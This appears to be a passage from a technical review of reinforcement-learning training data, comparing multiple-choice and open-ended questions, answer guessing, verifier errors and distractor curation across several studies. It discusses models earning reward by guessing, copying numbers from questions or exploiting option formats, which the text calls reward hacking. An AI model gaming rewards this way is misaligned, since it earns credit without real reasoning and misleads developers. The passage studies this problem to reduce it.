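The same team rewrites some mathematics problems so that their answers are whole numbers, which presumably makes them easier to grade but can also make them easier to guess. A model is less likely to guess $3\sqrt{2}/7$ than 5. ByteDance guarded against this when it built BeyondAIME, a test of 100 new competition-style problems. Its answers are also whole numbers, but the problem writers avoided trivial values, including any number that appears in the problem statement. This prevents a simple form of answer leakage, in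 which a model answers correctly by copying a number from the question.

Some multiple-choice questions don't work without their options. "Which of the following is a prime number?" has infinitely many correct answers once the list is removed. Guo and colleagues report that the developers of Nemotron-CrossThink convert suitable questions to an open-ended form and drop those that depend on their options.

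*FEVO* (Pang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) describes a project at the Chinese company Baidu that trained a model on finance, where much of the available material consists of multiple-choice exam questions. The team enlarged the training set by having DeepSeek-R1 turn each question into several open-ended ones, each incorporating one of the original options, including the wrong ones. For example, if the original asks which of four items is a current liability, the option "accounts payable" could lead to a question about where accounts payable belongs on a balance sheet, and the option "goodwill" could lead to another.

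Converting multiple-choice questions can also introduce errors. If goodwill is a wrong option in a question about current liabilities, the answer key shows only that goodwill isn't a current liability. A new question asking what goodwill is needs an answer from another source. Pang and colleagues recognised that a converted question might have no valid answer, and kept only the 32,000 that were clear, checkable, solvable and complete.

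None of the four criteria covers the number of plausible answers. The balance-sheet question lists no options, but a model that knows the main headings could still guess among them. The researchers write in places that conversion eliminates reward hacking, but their weaker claim, that it makes a lucky answer much less likely, is easier to accept.

The developers were stricter with the worked solutions that the model learned to imitate before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o checked each solution and rejected any that reached the right answer by luck. During reinforcement learning, the developers checked only the final answer, on the principle that "a correct final response validates the entire reasoning trajectory", which is false when the model guesses correctly.

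### Open-ended questions with guessable answers

Reflection, the company behind the Beam model, went further in late 2026 and tried to remove guessable questions in any format. It started with over a million mathematics and science questions. It dropped those with closed formats, those with few possible answers, those a model could answer by reciting a memorised definition or formula, and those that accidentally revealed their answer or made it trivial.

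Reflection compared answers across the whole collection to find questions whose answers appeared too often. A filter that looks at one question at a time can't make this comparison.

Reflection's explanation of the harm is more specific than Kimi's. The company says that guessable questions teach the model to guess in its chain of thought instead of deriving the answer, and that its reasoning then stops getting longer as training continues. This would be a serious problem for developers who rely on longer reasoning to solve harder problems. Reflection gives no training comparison to support the claim, and the theory of noisy rewards supports it only when a guess earns more reward than an honest attempt.

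Reflection also removed questions that the model could often solve at the start of training when allowed only a little reasoning. This resembles Kimi's test, except that the model may write a little, so the filter can catch shortcuts that take a line or two. In most cases, Reflection did not allow answers longer than 200 characters, partly to stop the model from hedging. A model that wrote new university-level mathematics questions had to solve each one itself and revise any that had a one- or two-line shortcut.

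Making a question gradable can also make it easier to guess. Reflection turned requests for derivations on science forums into questions with short answers. In its example, a request to derive the moment of inertia of a uniform disk becomes a request to state it. The answer, $\tfrac{1}{2}MR^2$, is in any introductory physics textbook, so a model can recite it, and Reflection's filter for memorised formulas should remove the converted question. To prevent leakage, the model rewriting a question could add missing units or conventions but wasn't allowed to hint at the value.

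With a million questions, a model has to apply criteria such as "the wording suggests a short list of candidates". Mohl and colleagues tested two models on a similar judgement, whether agents could pass a task by guessing, and compared the results with human grades on 79 records of agents at work. GPT-5.4 caught 93% of the vulnerable cases and wrongly flagged 14% of the sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 44% and wrongly flagged 6%.

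If 10% of a developer's 100,000 questions were guessable, a filter with GPT-5.4's error rates would leave 700 guessable questions and throw away 12,600 good ones. A filter with Sonnet's error rates would leave 5,600 guessable questions and throw away 5,400 good ones. These figures are only rough, because the models in the study were judging long records of agents using tools, not short questions. The samples were also small, with a 95% interval of 29% to 64% around Sonnet's detection rate, and the human graders could see the models' verdicts, which probably raised the agreement. Still, the choice of model clearly matters a great deal, and a developer who reports only that a model filtered out guessable questions has left out important information about the filter's error rates.

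### Developers who keep closed formats

Other developers train on closed formats and value their reliable grading. Besides its multiple-choice science questions, *DeepSeek-R1* describes a separate set of 15,000 logic problems, which includes multiple-choice logic puzzles, brain teasers and knowledge questions collected from the web. DeepSeek chose multiple choice for these questions to make assessment objective and consistent. The Kimi team also wanted objective assessment, but concluded that choosing the correct letter was poor evidence of correct reasoning.

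DeepSeek's choice could also affect a later stage of training. After a first round of reinforcement learning, the company collected new responses from the model, kept the correct ones and trained on them by imitation. A filter that checks only final answers also keeps responses that reached the right answer by luck. Science and logic together supplied about 20,500 of the 805,000 examples, which limited the possible damage.

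*Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and mathematics, shows that the practice has continued. Its reward function scores answers to questions with one correct option, questions with several, matching lists, and questions that pair an assertion with a reason. Some of these formats are harder to guess than others. If one or more of four options can be correct and the model must name the exact combination, there are 15 possible answers, so a random guess succeeds 6.7% of the time, compared with 25% when exactly one option is correct.

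The same reward accepts numerical answers within 1% of the reference value. When the reference is 500, every whole number from 495 to 505 passes, which makes a random guess 11 times as likely to succeed as under exact matching. A verifier can therefore make an open-ended question easier to guess without changing its wording. *Aryabhata 2* also describes a score for the length of the written solution and its balance with the reasoning before it. This score may discourage guesses given without explanation, but a guess with a long explanation would also satisfy it.

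A few teams have even moved towards closed formats. For tasks with no single correct answer to check, *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) shows the model two responses and asks which is better. A simple rule can grade the choice, but a blind guess succeeds half the time. Developers can't fix this by removing the options, because these tasks have no short answer for the model to produce.

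*BioAlchemy* (2026), a project that makes training data from biology papers, includes instructions for a model to write multiple-choice questions with plausible distractors. The instructions specify the position of the correct answer, so a developer can spread correct answers evenly over the positions. A model answering the questions then gains nothing by preferring one letter. Distractors can still be weak, because the instructions rely on the writing model to judge what is plausible.

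### How much the developers' reasons prove

The Kimi, *Big-Math*, ByteDance, Baidu and Reflection teams all decided that guessable questions were worth removing or rewriting. Their agreement deserves some weight because developers see thousands of training responses that outsiders don't, and they are reluctant to discard data they have paid to collect. But they also read one another's reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent findings would be.

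The decision to filter may also depend on how many questions a developer has. A company with a million questions can remove the guessable ones and still have plenty left, so filtering may be worthwhile even if the harm is slight. A team working on medicine or law, where much of the checkable material is multiple-choice, might lose most of its training set. Differences in supply could therefore explain much of the disagreement, even if no developer has better evidence about the harm than the others.

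Comparing the finished models doesn't show whether converting multiple-choice questions helps. *Seed1.5-Thinking* reports 86.7% on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and describes this as significantly better than R1. ByteDance converted its multiple-choice questions and DeepSeek kept its own, but the companies also used different base models, training algorithms, verifiers and mathematics problems, any of which could account for the gap. R1 shows that a strong reasoning model can be trained with 22,000 multiple-choice questions, though not whether it would have been better without them.

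Pang and colleagues trained a second model for comparison, which skipped the finance reading and the worked solutions and went straight to reinforcement learning. Its weaker results suggest that those earlier stages help, but they don't show whether converting multiple-choice questions helps. *Big-Math* presents a dataset and reports no training run.

As late as August 2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* called its account of guess-and-verify a conjecture and named a controlled training experiment as the natural next step. Such an experiment is hard to arrange because removing multiple-choice questions from the *Big-Math* collection would also remove a lot of Chinese school mathematics, and rewriting them would introduce errors and change their difficulty. To isolate the effect of guessing, a researcher has to train the same model on the same questions with and without their answer options.

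## Training runs that remove the options

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, came close to running that experiment. They had a language model rewrite multiple-choice questions about images as open-ended ones. They then used GRPO to train two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, separately on each version.

In one of their examples, a model can pick the right option without analysing the refrigeration cycle in the question. The task is to find the cycle's coefficient of performance (the rate of cooling divided by the power used) and the power needed for 150 kW of cooling. The options are 4.07 and 31.8 kW, 4.97 and 33.8 kW, and 4.87 and 30.8 kW. The first number must equal 150 divided by the second, so a model can check each pair with one division, and only the last pair passes. The rewritten question requires the same two numbers but gives no options.

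### How the rewriting works, and what it changes

Deleting the options would have made many questions unusable. Liu and colleagues used a language model to check which questions still had a single clear answer without them. The share that did was only 48.9% in a sample from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of academic subjects, and 44.1% in MMMU, a college-level test with images. The others asked "which of the following", left a sentence for the options to finish, called for an opinion, or had several right answers, only one of which was among the options.

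Their system, ReVeL, keeps many of these questions by treating each type of answer differently.

| Type of answer | What the rewriting does | How ReVeL grades the response |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Moves the units and the required format into the question | Rule that matches the numbers |
| Keyword, such as a name or date | Asks for the term and lists acceptable variants | Rule that matches any variant |
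| Short factual statement | Asks a direct question with one checkable answer | Language model as judge |
| Dependent on the options | Turns each option into a statement to mark true or false | Rule that matches the whole list |

For a question about the make of a car in a photograph, for instance, the grader accepts "BMW", "BMW AG" or "Bayerische Motoren Werke". That question is still fairly guessable, because there are a limited number of common makes.

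A true/false list of five statements has 32 possible answers, so a blind guess should succeed about 3% of the time. But if the original question had one correct option, exactly one statement is true. A model that learns this during training can mark one statement true at random and be right 20% of the time, as often as on the original question. Models don't seem to assume this before such training. When Liu and colleagues converted another test in this way, 63% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers marked more than one statement true, as did 72% of GPT-5's.

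Rewriting can also change what a question tests. The rewriting model is given the correct answer and can include part of it in the new wording. One original question asks the model to complete the sentence "Goya created this work while", and the options are political exile, service as a soldier, work as the king's court painter and study in Rome. The new version asks what professional position Goya held at the time, which rules out exile and study and makes court painter an easy guess for anyone who has heard of Goya. In a chemistry example, the original asks which statement about an ion's geometry is true. The new version asks how the ion's two carbon and two oxygen atoms are arranged, so the model answering it no longer has to work out which atoms matter.

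Removing the options also makes errors in the original question more serious. The refrigeration question gives the evaporator's temperature as 212°C, almost certainly a garbled −12°C, since the evaporator is the cold part of a refrigerator. The rewritten version repeats the mistake. A model that could see the options would get the right answer anyway, but without them it can't if it takes the temperature at face value.

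### What happened when the models trained on each version

The next table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over four tests, each used in its multiple-choice form and in a version that ReVeL rewrote.

| Training questions | 3B, multiple-choice | 3B, open-ended | 7B, multiple-choice | 7B, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.6 | 21.3 | 43.7 | 28.5 |
| Original multiple-choice | 40.5 | 19.7 | 47.8 | 24.7 |
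| Original multiple-choice, plus other open-ended questions | 41.8 | 21.8 | 47.8 | 29.5 |
| Rewritten | 40.7 | 28.0 | 46.8 | 34.0 |
| Rewritten, plus other open-ended questions | 40.9 | 27.2 | 46.5 | 33.0 |

Training on the original questions raised multiple-choice scores by about four points but lowered open-ended scores by 1.6 points in the smaller model and 3.8 in the larger, so the gap between the two scores widened by 5.5 and 7.9 points. Training on the rewritten questions raised multiple-choice scores almost as much, and raised open-ended scores by 6.7 points in the smaller model and 5.5 in the larger. Liu and colleagues describe this as a gain of about six points, which is relative to the starting models. Compared with training on the original questions, the gain is 8.3 and 9.3 points.

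Both versions came from the same roughly 5,000 questions in a collection called ViRL, and the researchers used the same training settings for both. (They rewrote 20,000 questions in all, but the other 15,000 came from a different collection, and they report no multiple-choice run on those for comparison.) The design is good in these respects, but it is harder to accept the tests as neutral.

A model trained only on multiple-choice questions gets no practice in writing any answer except a letter. When Liu and colleagues added ViRL's own open-ended questions to the training set, the losses on open-ended tests disappeared, which suggests the multiple-choice questions hadn't done lasting damage to the models' reasoning. With the same open-ended questions in both training sets, the advantage of rewriting falls to 5.4 points for the smaller model and 3.5 for the larger. On the multiple-choice tests,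 training on the original questions gives higher scores, by 0.9 and 1.3 points.

The rewritten training questions also taught the models the conventions of the rewritten tests, because the same system produced both. This matters most for EMMA, a physics and chemistry test, where half of the rewritten questions are true/false lists. If every list had four statements, a model that had learned only to mark one statement true at random would get a quarter of the lists right, which would add 12.6 points to its overall EMMA score. Training on rewritten questions raised the smaller model's open-ended EMMA score by 12.9 points, from 5.7% to 18.6%, but raised its multiple-choice score on the same test by only 2.4 points. The similarity between 12.6 and 12.9 could be a coincidence, since the lists vary in length, but learning the format could plausibly explain most of the open-ended gain.

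With EMMA excluded and the extra open-ended questions given to both models, rewriting is ahead by 3.0 points in the smaller model and 2.6 in the larger. This is probably the study's best estimate of the benefit of rewriting. Rewriting is ahead on all three remaining tests at both sizes, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study reports only one score for each configuration and no measure of how much scores vary between runs.

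The harm from multiple-choice training also depends on how the open-ended test is built. After training on the original questions, the larger model's score fell by 6.6 points on the rewritten MMLU-Pro, but by only 0.6 on the MMLU-Pro questions that still make sense with their options deleted. On MMMU, the corresponding drops were 6.6 and 4.3 points. Liu and colleagues didn't run the options-deleted test on the models trained on rewritten questions, so it's unclear how much of those models' advantage remains outside ReVeL's own formats.

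### Better answers or better-placed answers

The grading could also have been more accurate for some models than for others. Liu and colleagues checked it on 600 responses, but these came from models that hadn't been through either kind of training. A model trained over thousands of attempts to answer with a single letter may give a correct open-ended answer in a form the grading rules don't recognise.

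Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, found a large effect of this kind in published models that others had trained by RLVR, mainly on mathematics. In one example, the original model ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model puts the letter B in a box. Both answers are correct, but a grading program that reads only boxes marks the first wrong.

Lyu compared four models of about 7 billion parameters with the models they were trained from, using three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points with answer-reading programs copied from public code, but only 4.0 points on the same responses with a program that also read answers stated in the text. Lyu attributes 82% of the apparent improvement to where the models put their answers, or 77% when independent language models read the answers. The share was still 79% when the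 prompt asked for the answer in a box. In a 32-billion-parameter pair trained by another method, almost none of the gain came from answer placement.

These models didn't differ in whether they had trained with options, so Lyu's result isn't evidence for or against removing options. But the differences in Liu and colleagues' averages are small compared with the discrepancies Lyu measured. When different programs graded the same responses, the highest and lowest gains were typically 15 points apart. Lyu's remedy is to grade the stored responses again with a second program. This requires no new training and could be applied to any of the comparisons in this section.

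### Deleting the options from a larger mixture

In *NEMOTRON-CROSSTHINK*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) took the simpler approach of deleting the options. Their collection contained 588,645 questions in mathematics, science, law and other subjects, about half of them multiple-choice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a sample of these, then again with the multiple-choice questions converted to open-ended ones.

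The researchers discarded questions that are incomplete without their options. They also dropped open-ended questions whose reference answers were longer than ten words, because their verifier required an exact match and long answers can be worded in too many ways.

| Training format | Five general tests | Two mathematics tests | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 50.52 | 68.50 | 55.66 |
| All open-ended | 51.30 | 70.80 | 56.87 |

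The open-ended run scored 1.21 points higher overall, which Akter and colleagues attribute to the removal of lucky guesses. The general tests are mostly multiple-choice, which should have favoured the mixed run if it favoured either, but the open-ended run still did slightly better on them. This result complements Liu and colleagues' experiment, where the open-ended tests favoured the rewritten questions.

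However, more than half of the overall difference comes from the two mathematics tests. One of them, AMC23, has only 40 questions, so a single answer changes the seven-test average by 0.36 points. A difference of 1.21 points is small when four answers on that test could produce it.

The two runs had equal amounts of training but probably used different questions, since the filters for incomplete questions and long answers apply only to the open-ended version. The selection of questions can easily have effects of this size. In another experiment by Akter and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter model gained 2.15 points when it was trained only on questions that a smaller model had answered incorrectly.

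They also found that short answers beat long ones by 1.20 points. A short answer was the option's letter alone, and a long answer was the letter followed by the option's text. Both runs used mostly multiple-choice questions, and neither limited the reasoning. The likely cause is the exact-match verifier. If the correct option is "(A) Sky is blue" and the model writes that the sky is generally blue most times, it gets no reward despite choosing the right letter. In these experiments, then, avoiding grading errors was worth about as much as removing the options.

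### Comparisons that found no benefit, or the opposite

In their study of distractors, Guo and colleagues tested three ways of converting medical questions. They found no benefit for Qwen2-7B and a gain of 1.0 to 1.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

*Asking like Socrates* (2025) reports that options helped in training a model to answer questions about satellite and aerial images. Its developers turned free-form questions into multiple-choice ones and trained on each version with the same reinforcement learning setup. The model trained on multiple-choice questions scored higher on every measure. Its reward also rose smoothly during training, while the free-form reward swung up and down. The smoother reward doesn't by itself show better reasoning, because guessing keeps the average reward above zero and options make grading simpler. The higher test scores are stronger evidence, provided the test didn't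 favour the multiple-choice format.

In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, the model trains on tasks such as creative writing by choosing the better of two responses. The paper reports an average gain of 3.29 points on seven open-ended benchmarks over training on scores from a reward model, which is a language model trained to rate responses. So even a two-option question may be a better training signal than an unreliable grader.

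A developer can also use both formats. *CX-Mind* (2025) describes a model for reading chest X-rays, whose developers tried leaving out each kind of question during reinforcement learning. On open-ended questions about which diseases an image shows, accuracy fell by 6.32% without the closed-format questions and by 6.81% without the open-ended ones. For summaries of findings, the drops were 6.03% and 4.74%, respectively. Each removal also reduced the amount of training material, so these figures don't show which format is more useful per question. They suggest, though, that discarding closed-format questions without rewriting them can hurt even a model intended for open-ended use.

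### When the verifier rejects correct answers

Much of the disagreement between these experiments could come from grading. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured how often a widely used rule-based verifier rejects correct answers to mathematics problems. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of the about 250,000 questions in the *Big-Math* dataset four times, and collected 226,000 responses that the verifier had marked wrong. Two language models regraded these responses and agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers read 200 of those 87,000 and disagreed with the models on one.

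False negatives made up 38.5% of the rejected responses and about 9% of all the responses, of which there were roughly a million. The most common cause was ordinary language in the model's answer or the reference answer, followed by formatting differences, such as a missing space, and differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. Among questions from Chinese school examinations, more than half of the rejected responses were correct. This is a problem for conversion because most of the multiple-choice questions that Albalak and colleagues removed from the same collection came from such examinations.

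A conversion system can do much better if it chooses answers that are easy to grade. ReVeL makes between 70% and 96% of the questions in its four tests gradable by rule. In the check on 600 responses, its combination of rules and a language model rejected 3.2% of correct answers and accepted 0.3% of wrong ones. Together with the overall accuracy of 98.5%, these figures imply that only about 2% of the responses it rejected were correct. A language model judging everything was slightly less accurate overall, at 97.3%. The rules were worse on MMMU, where they rejected 6.8% of correct answers and the language model rejected none. One difficulty for the rules is that a range of numbers can be written with a dash, a tilde or the word "to", and no list of rules covers every variant.

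False negatives would have to be very common to cancel the benefit of removing the options, at least in the earlier example of a model that reasons soundly 10% of the time and otherwise guesses. On a four-option question, soundness accounts for 23% of the variation in that model's advantages. If nobody can guess the open-ended version and the verifier rejects a quarter of correct answers at random, soundness accounts for 73%. The verifier would have to reject three-quarters of correct answers to make the open-ended question as noisy as the four-option one. Learning would then be slow, because with 16 responses per question, two-thirds of the groups would contain no reward.

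For a model that already reasons soundly 90% of the time, the first two figures swap. The four-option question gives the cleaner signal (73%), and the open-ended question, with a quarter of correct answers rejected, gives the noisier one (23%). Removing the options therefore makes most sense for hard questions.

This calculation makes the open-ended version look better than it is in one respect, because it assumes that false negatives occur at random. If a question's natural answer uses a notation that the verifier can't read, a model can reason perfectly and never earn a reward. If the verifier accepts some forms of an answer and rejects others, training teaches the model which forms to use, which isn't necessarily bad but isn't what the question was meant to teach.

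Xu and colleagues tracked the verifier's wrong rejections during training on 5,000 hard questions. It wrongly rejected about 20% of responses on average, and by the end it had rejected at least one correct response to about half of the questions. Early in training, the verifier found no correct response to about 50% of questions, while the language models found none for 35%. The rate of wrong rejections is probably lower for an ordinary training set, because the researchers chose questions with low measured pass rates, and a question can have a low pass rate because the verifier keeps rejecting correct answers to it.

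Their remedy, TinyV, is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks answers the rule-based verifier rejects. It added about 6% overhead to training. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with and without it, on questions they chose because correct answers to them had been marked wrong. With TinyV, the models' average scores on four mathematics tests were 2.6 and 2.8 points higher. Most of that gain came from a test they had built from problems with hard-to-grade answers, on which scores rose by 10.0 and 6.4 points. On the three standard tests, the average gains were only 0.2 and 1.6 points.

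Developers could avoid false negatives by training only on questions with simple answers, such as plain numbers, but this also seems to lower scores on questions whose answers are harder to grade. Xu and colleagues trained the same two models on 5,000 simple-answer questions. The models scored 53.0% and 55.8% on the test with hard-to-grade answers, which was marked by a language model. Models trained on the harder-to-grade questions with the same rule-based verifier scored 58.6% and 62.7%, even though the verifier had rejected many of their correct answers during training. The two training sets contained different problems, so the form of the answers may not be the only cause of the difference.

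## Training runs that keep the closed format and change its options

Developers who worry about guessing can keep the multiple-choice format, which is easy to grade, and improve the wrong options. Guo and colleagues argue that removing the options loses useful information, because a distractor written by an expert often captures a particular misconception, and a model that falls for it goes unrewarded. Liu and colleagues, who built ReVeL, instead emphasize the shortcuts that options allow.

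### Two options or ten

Guo and colleagues took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and set aside 1,413 for testing. They made versions with two, four, six, eight and ten options by keeping the right answer and drawing distractors at random. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on each version and tested every trained model on all five. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on the two-option and ten-option tests.

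| Options in training | Llama, 2-option test | Llama, 10-option test | Qwen, 2-option test | Qwen, 10-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.27 | 52.44 | 77.61 | 46.66 |
| 4 | 79.95 | 56.19 | 72.15 | 48.57 |
| 6 | 79.57 | 57.87 | 71.17 | 49.68 |
| 8 | 76.76 | 58.17 | 67.68 | 48.37 |
| 10 | 76.98 | 58.61 | 68.68 | 50.07 |

Models generally did best when the training questions had about as many options as the test questions. But the number of training options made little difference to the average score across all five tests. Llama averaged 63.1% after two-option training and between 65.5% and 66.1% after the other runs, while Qwen's averages ranged from 57.2% to 59.2% with no clear trend. Guo and colleagues conclude that people overestimate the importance of the number of options. The small difference fits the theory that luck mostly slows learning without reversing it.

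Part of the mismatch effect has little to do with reasoning, because a model trained on two options has only been rewarded for answering A or B. When the researchers spread the correct answers evenly over the letters A to J, the models trained on two options still chose A and B too often, while those trained on ten chose the letters almost evenly.

The mismatch can also hurt when a model is trained on more options than it is tested on. After ten-option training, Qwen scored 50.07% on ten options and 68.68% on two. If it either knew an answer or guessed blindly, the ten-option score implies that it knew 44.5% of the answers and should have scored about 72% on two options. Llama's two-option score was almost exactly what the same calculation predicts.

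Results for a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, give a clearer reason to train with more options, because Guo and colleagues also report its scores before training. Two-option training raised its two-option score from 81.88% to 86.13% but left its ten-option score almost unchanged (62.63% to 62.92%). Ten-option training raised both, to 83.79% and 67.94%. A developer who doesn't know how many options a model's questions will have could also mix the option counts in training. For Llama, a mixture of all five counts did about as well on average as the best single count, and for Qwen it was about average.

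Extra options are easy to produce. The researchers cut the training questions down to two options and had language models write eight new distractors for each question. Qwen's ten-option score rose from 46.66% to 50.71% with distractors it had written itself, slightly higher than its score with the original ten options. Llama's rose from 52.44% to 56.12%, 2.5 points below its score with the originals. Using distractors from GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, raised neither score by more than 0.2 points over the models' own distractors. The new options made guessing harder and also gave the models practice with the letters C to J, so the experiment doesn't show which of these helped.

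### Strong and weak distractors

A distractor is strong if it attracts a model that gets the question wrong. Guo and colleagues measure this by having a model answer each question eight times and calculating

$$\hat{s}_j = \frac{\text{number of responses that choose distractor } j}{\text{number of wrong responses}}$$

Suppose the primes question offers 15, 14, 16 and 35, and in eight attempts the model answers 15 three times, 16 four times, 14 once and 35 never. The strengths are 0.8 for 16, 0.2 for 14 and 0 for 35. If the model is never wrong, every distractor gets a strength of 0.

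This is a coarse measure. It counts only wrong responses, so a distractor that the model picks once in eight attempts gets the maximum strength of 1 if the other seven attempts are right. With nine distractors and eight attempts, at least one distractor must have a strength of 0.

The researchers then reduced each training question to two options, the right answer and one of the nine distractors. They chose the distractor at random, or took the strongest or weakest one, and tested the trained models on ten-option questions.

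| Distractor kept in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest, judged by the model being trained | 49.36 | 39.87 |
| Random | 52.44 | 46.66 |
| Strongest, judged by the model being trained | 53.22 | 46.98 |
| Strongest, judged by DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.13 | 46.41 |

A blind guess has a 50% chance of success in every row, so these differences must come from the distractors. Keeping only the weakest distractor lowered Qwen's score by 6.8 points and Llama's by 3.1 points compared with choosing one at random. Picking the strongest raised the scores by only 0.3 and 0.8 points, which is too little to mean much on a test of 1,413 questions. The experiment is good evidence for avoiding weak distractors, but it only weakly supports searching for the strongest ones.

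With the weakest distractors, the models wrote shorter responses, and the share of questions they answered correctly on every attempt rose quickly. Guo and colleagues infer that the models learned to skip detailed reasoning, which would mean that weak distractors train models into a bad habit. But a question that a model always gets right produces no update, so the models may also have had less to learn from, in which case weak distractors waste training time. The results fit both explanations. Scores for the untrained models on the same test would have helped to separate the two, but the comparison doesn't include them.

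### Replacing the weak ones

Guo and colleagues used this measure to build Iterative Distractor Curation, a procedure for improving existing questions. In the earlier version of the primes question with the options 15, 28, 35 and 50, for example, the model being trained answers several times, giving only a letter and no reasoning. If it never picks 28, 35 or 50, the procedure marks all three places as open.

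A second model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, then writes three candidate distractors, say 14, 16 and 17. If the first model picks 16 three times, 14 once and 17 never, the procedure keeps 16 and 14, and the second model writes another candidate to replace 17. Once the question has three distractors, the second model writes one new candidate at a time. Each is tested in place of the weakest distractor and kept if it is stronger.

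After seven rounds, the procedure chooses the version with the most distractors that the model picked at least once. If several versions tie, it takes the one with the lowest pass rate. It then fills any remaining places with original distractors. For about 10,000 questions, this took an hour and a half on eight graphics processors, compared with 18 to 20 hours for the training.

The method risks giving a question a second correct answer, because the most attractive candidates for a wrong option are often correct. Among candidates for 5,000 medical questions, the researchers found 652 that meant the same as the right answer, such as "thiamine" where the answer was vitamin B1. A language model checks for these and rejects them.

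However, the check's instructions are to reject a candidate only if it means exactly the same as the correct answer. If the answer is "pneumococcal pneumonia", the candidate "bacterial pneumonia" would pass because it is less specific, though a doctor might accept it as correct. The procedure would tend to keep it, because the model would often choose it. It is unknown how many second correct answers get through this way. The paper's worked example, a question about heart murmurs, doesn't help to judge the new distractors, because the three it presents as new match the original ones word for word.

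### Curated distractors against conversion

The main comparison used MedQA, a set of four-option questions from medical examinations. Guo and colleagues trained on the original questions, on three kinds of converted questions and on questions with improved distractors. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over five medical tests.

| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
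| None (starting model) | 39.39 | 48.63 |
| Original multiple-choice | 40.89 | 49.45 |
| Options deleted from every question | 40.83 | 50.46 |
| Options deleted, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.89 | 50.91 |
| Rewritten as open-ended by a language model | 40.36 | 50.49 |
| Multiple-choice with improved distractors | 42.62 | 51.90 |

The gains of 3.23 and 3.27 points in the paper's summary are relative to the untrained models. Better distractors added 1.73 points for Qwen and 2.45 for Llama compared with training on the original questions, and 1.73 for Qwen and 0.99 for Llama compared with the best conversion.

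Four of the five tests are multiple-choice, which puts training on the converted questions at a disadvantage. The fifth, PubMedQA, asks about the findings of medical papers. Guo and colleagues count it as a short-answer test, but its answers are yes, no or maybe, so it is hardly open-ended. On PubMedQA, training with improved distractors gave Qwen a higher score than any of the three conversions did, but gave Llama a lower one. These results therefore don't contradict Liu and colleagues, who found the clearest benefit from rewriting on open-ended tests. If anything, it is surprising that Llama did better on mostly multiple-choice tests after training without options than after training on the original questions.

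The researchers repeated some runs three times to check whether the gains were due to chance. Improved distractors gave averages of 42.55% and 51.83%, with a standard deviation of 0.24 points. But the repeated "original" runs averaged 39.33% and 48.59%, which is close to the untrained models' scores in the main table and well below the scores for training on original questions. The repeats therefore seem to compare improved distractors with no training. If the other runs vary as little as these, gaps of one to two and a half points are still unlikely to be due to chance.

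Scores were also higher with new distractors in two further experiments. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 53.91% on medical questions after training on the original questions, and between 54.75% and 55.26% after training with distractors from five different generators. On law questions from MMLU-Pro, the same model averaged 68.32% after training on the originals and 71.05% with improved distractors. The law test contained only about 100 questions, so that gain amounts to roughly three more correct answers.

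Guo and colleagues also checked whether better distractors reduced false positives, meaning correct answers with flawed reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the reasoning in sampled responses, and people verified its judgements. On MedQA, the false-positive rate fell from 26% to 11% after curation, based on 200 pairs of responses. On MMLU-Pro, going from two options to ten lowered it from 24.1% to 9.5%. If blind guessing had been the only cause, five times as many options should have cut the rate to about 4.8%, so some of the false positives probably had other causes.

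The share of rewards that go to unsound reasoning may have fallen less sharply, because strong distractors also reduce the total number of rewards. For example, if the MedQA pass rate dropped from 60% to 45% at the same time, false positives would have fallen from 43% of rewards to 24%.

### Writing multiple-choice questions on purpose

The studies described so far started with exam questions that already had options. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make new multiple-choice questions from text that has no checkable answer, such as forum proofs, textbook explanations and programming solutions without tests. GPT-5 removes a few important steps from the text and writes plausible replacements for them. The model being trained then picks the passage that belongs in the gap. The researchers, most of them at NVIDIA, made more than 700,000 questions this way.

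In the first version, which was open-ended, a heavily trained model with 1.5 billion parameters had to write the missing passage. It tended to ignore the gap and solve the whole problem from scratch, so more than 83% of the questions never produced a reward. In the multiple-choice version, most questions were too easy with three options, because the model looked for flaws in the options instead of working out the missing steps. With nine options, more than 70% of the questions produced a mixture of right and wrong responses.

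Lu and colleagues treat a mixture of right and wrong answers as a sign of a useful question. But 16 blind guesses among nine options also produce such a mixture about 85% of the time, so test scores are better evidence of usefulness.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model had stopped improving on its original training data. Further training on that data raised its average scores by 0.63 points in mathematics, 0.95 in programming and 0.13 in science. Adding the new questions raised them by 2.71, 2.12 and 3.48 points in the same computing time. The mathematics and programming tests don't offer options, so what the model learned from choosing between passages seems to have carried over to tasks where it had to write the answer. The science test is multiple-choice, which may be one reason the gain there was largest.

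Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, showed the same pattern. Its average mathematics score fell from 71.65% to 70.36% with more of the old data and rose to 73.83% with the new questions, although the run with the new questions was longer (270 steps against 156).

These results show that adding closed-format questions can be better than adding no new material. The options could still do harm, since nobody trained the same model on a workable open-ended version of the questions. The existing data also stayed in the mixture, so the models kept practising open-ended answers. Liu and colleagues found that such practice was enough to prevent the losses they saw after purely multiple-choice training.

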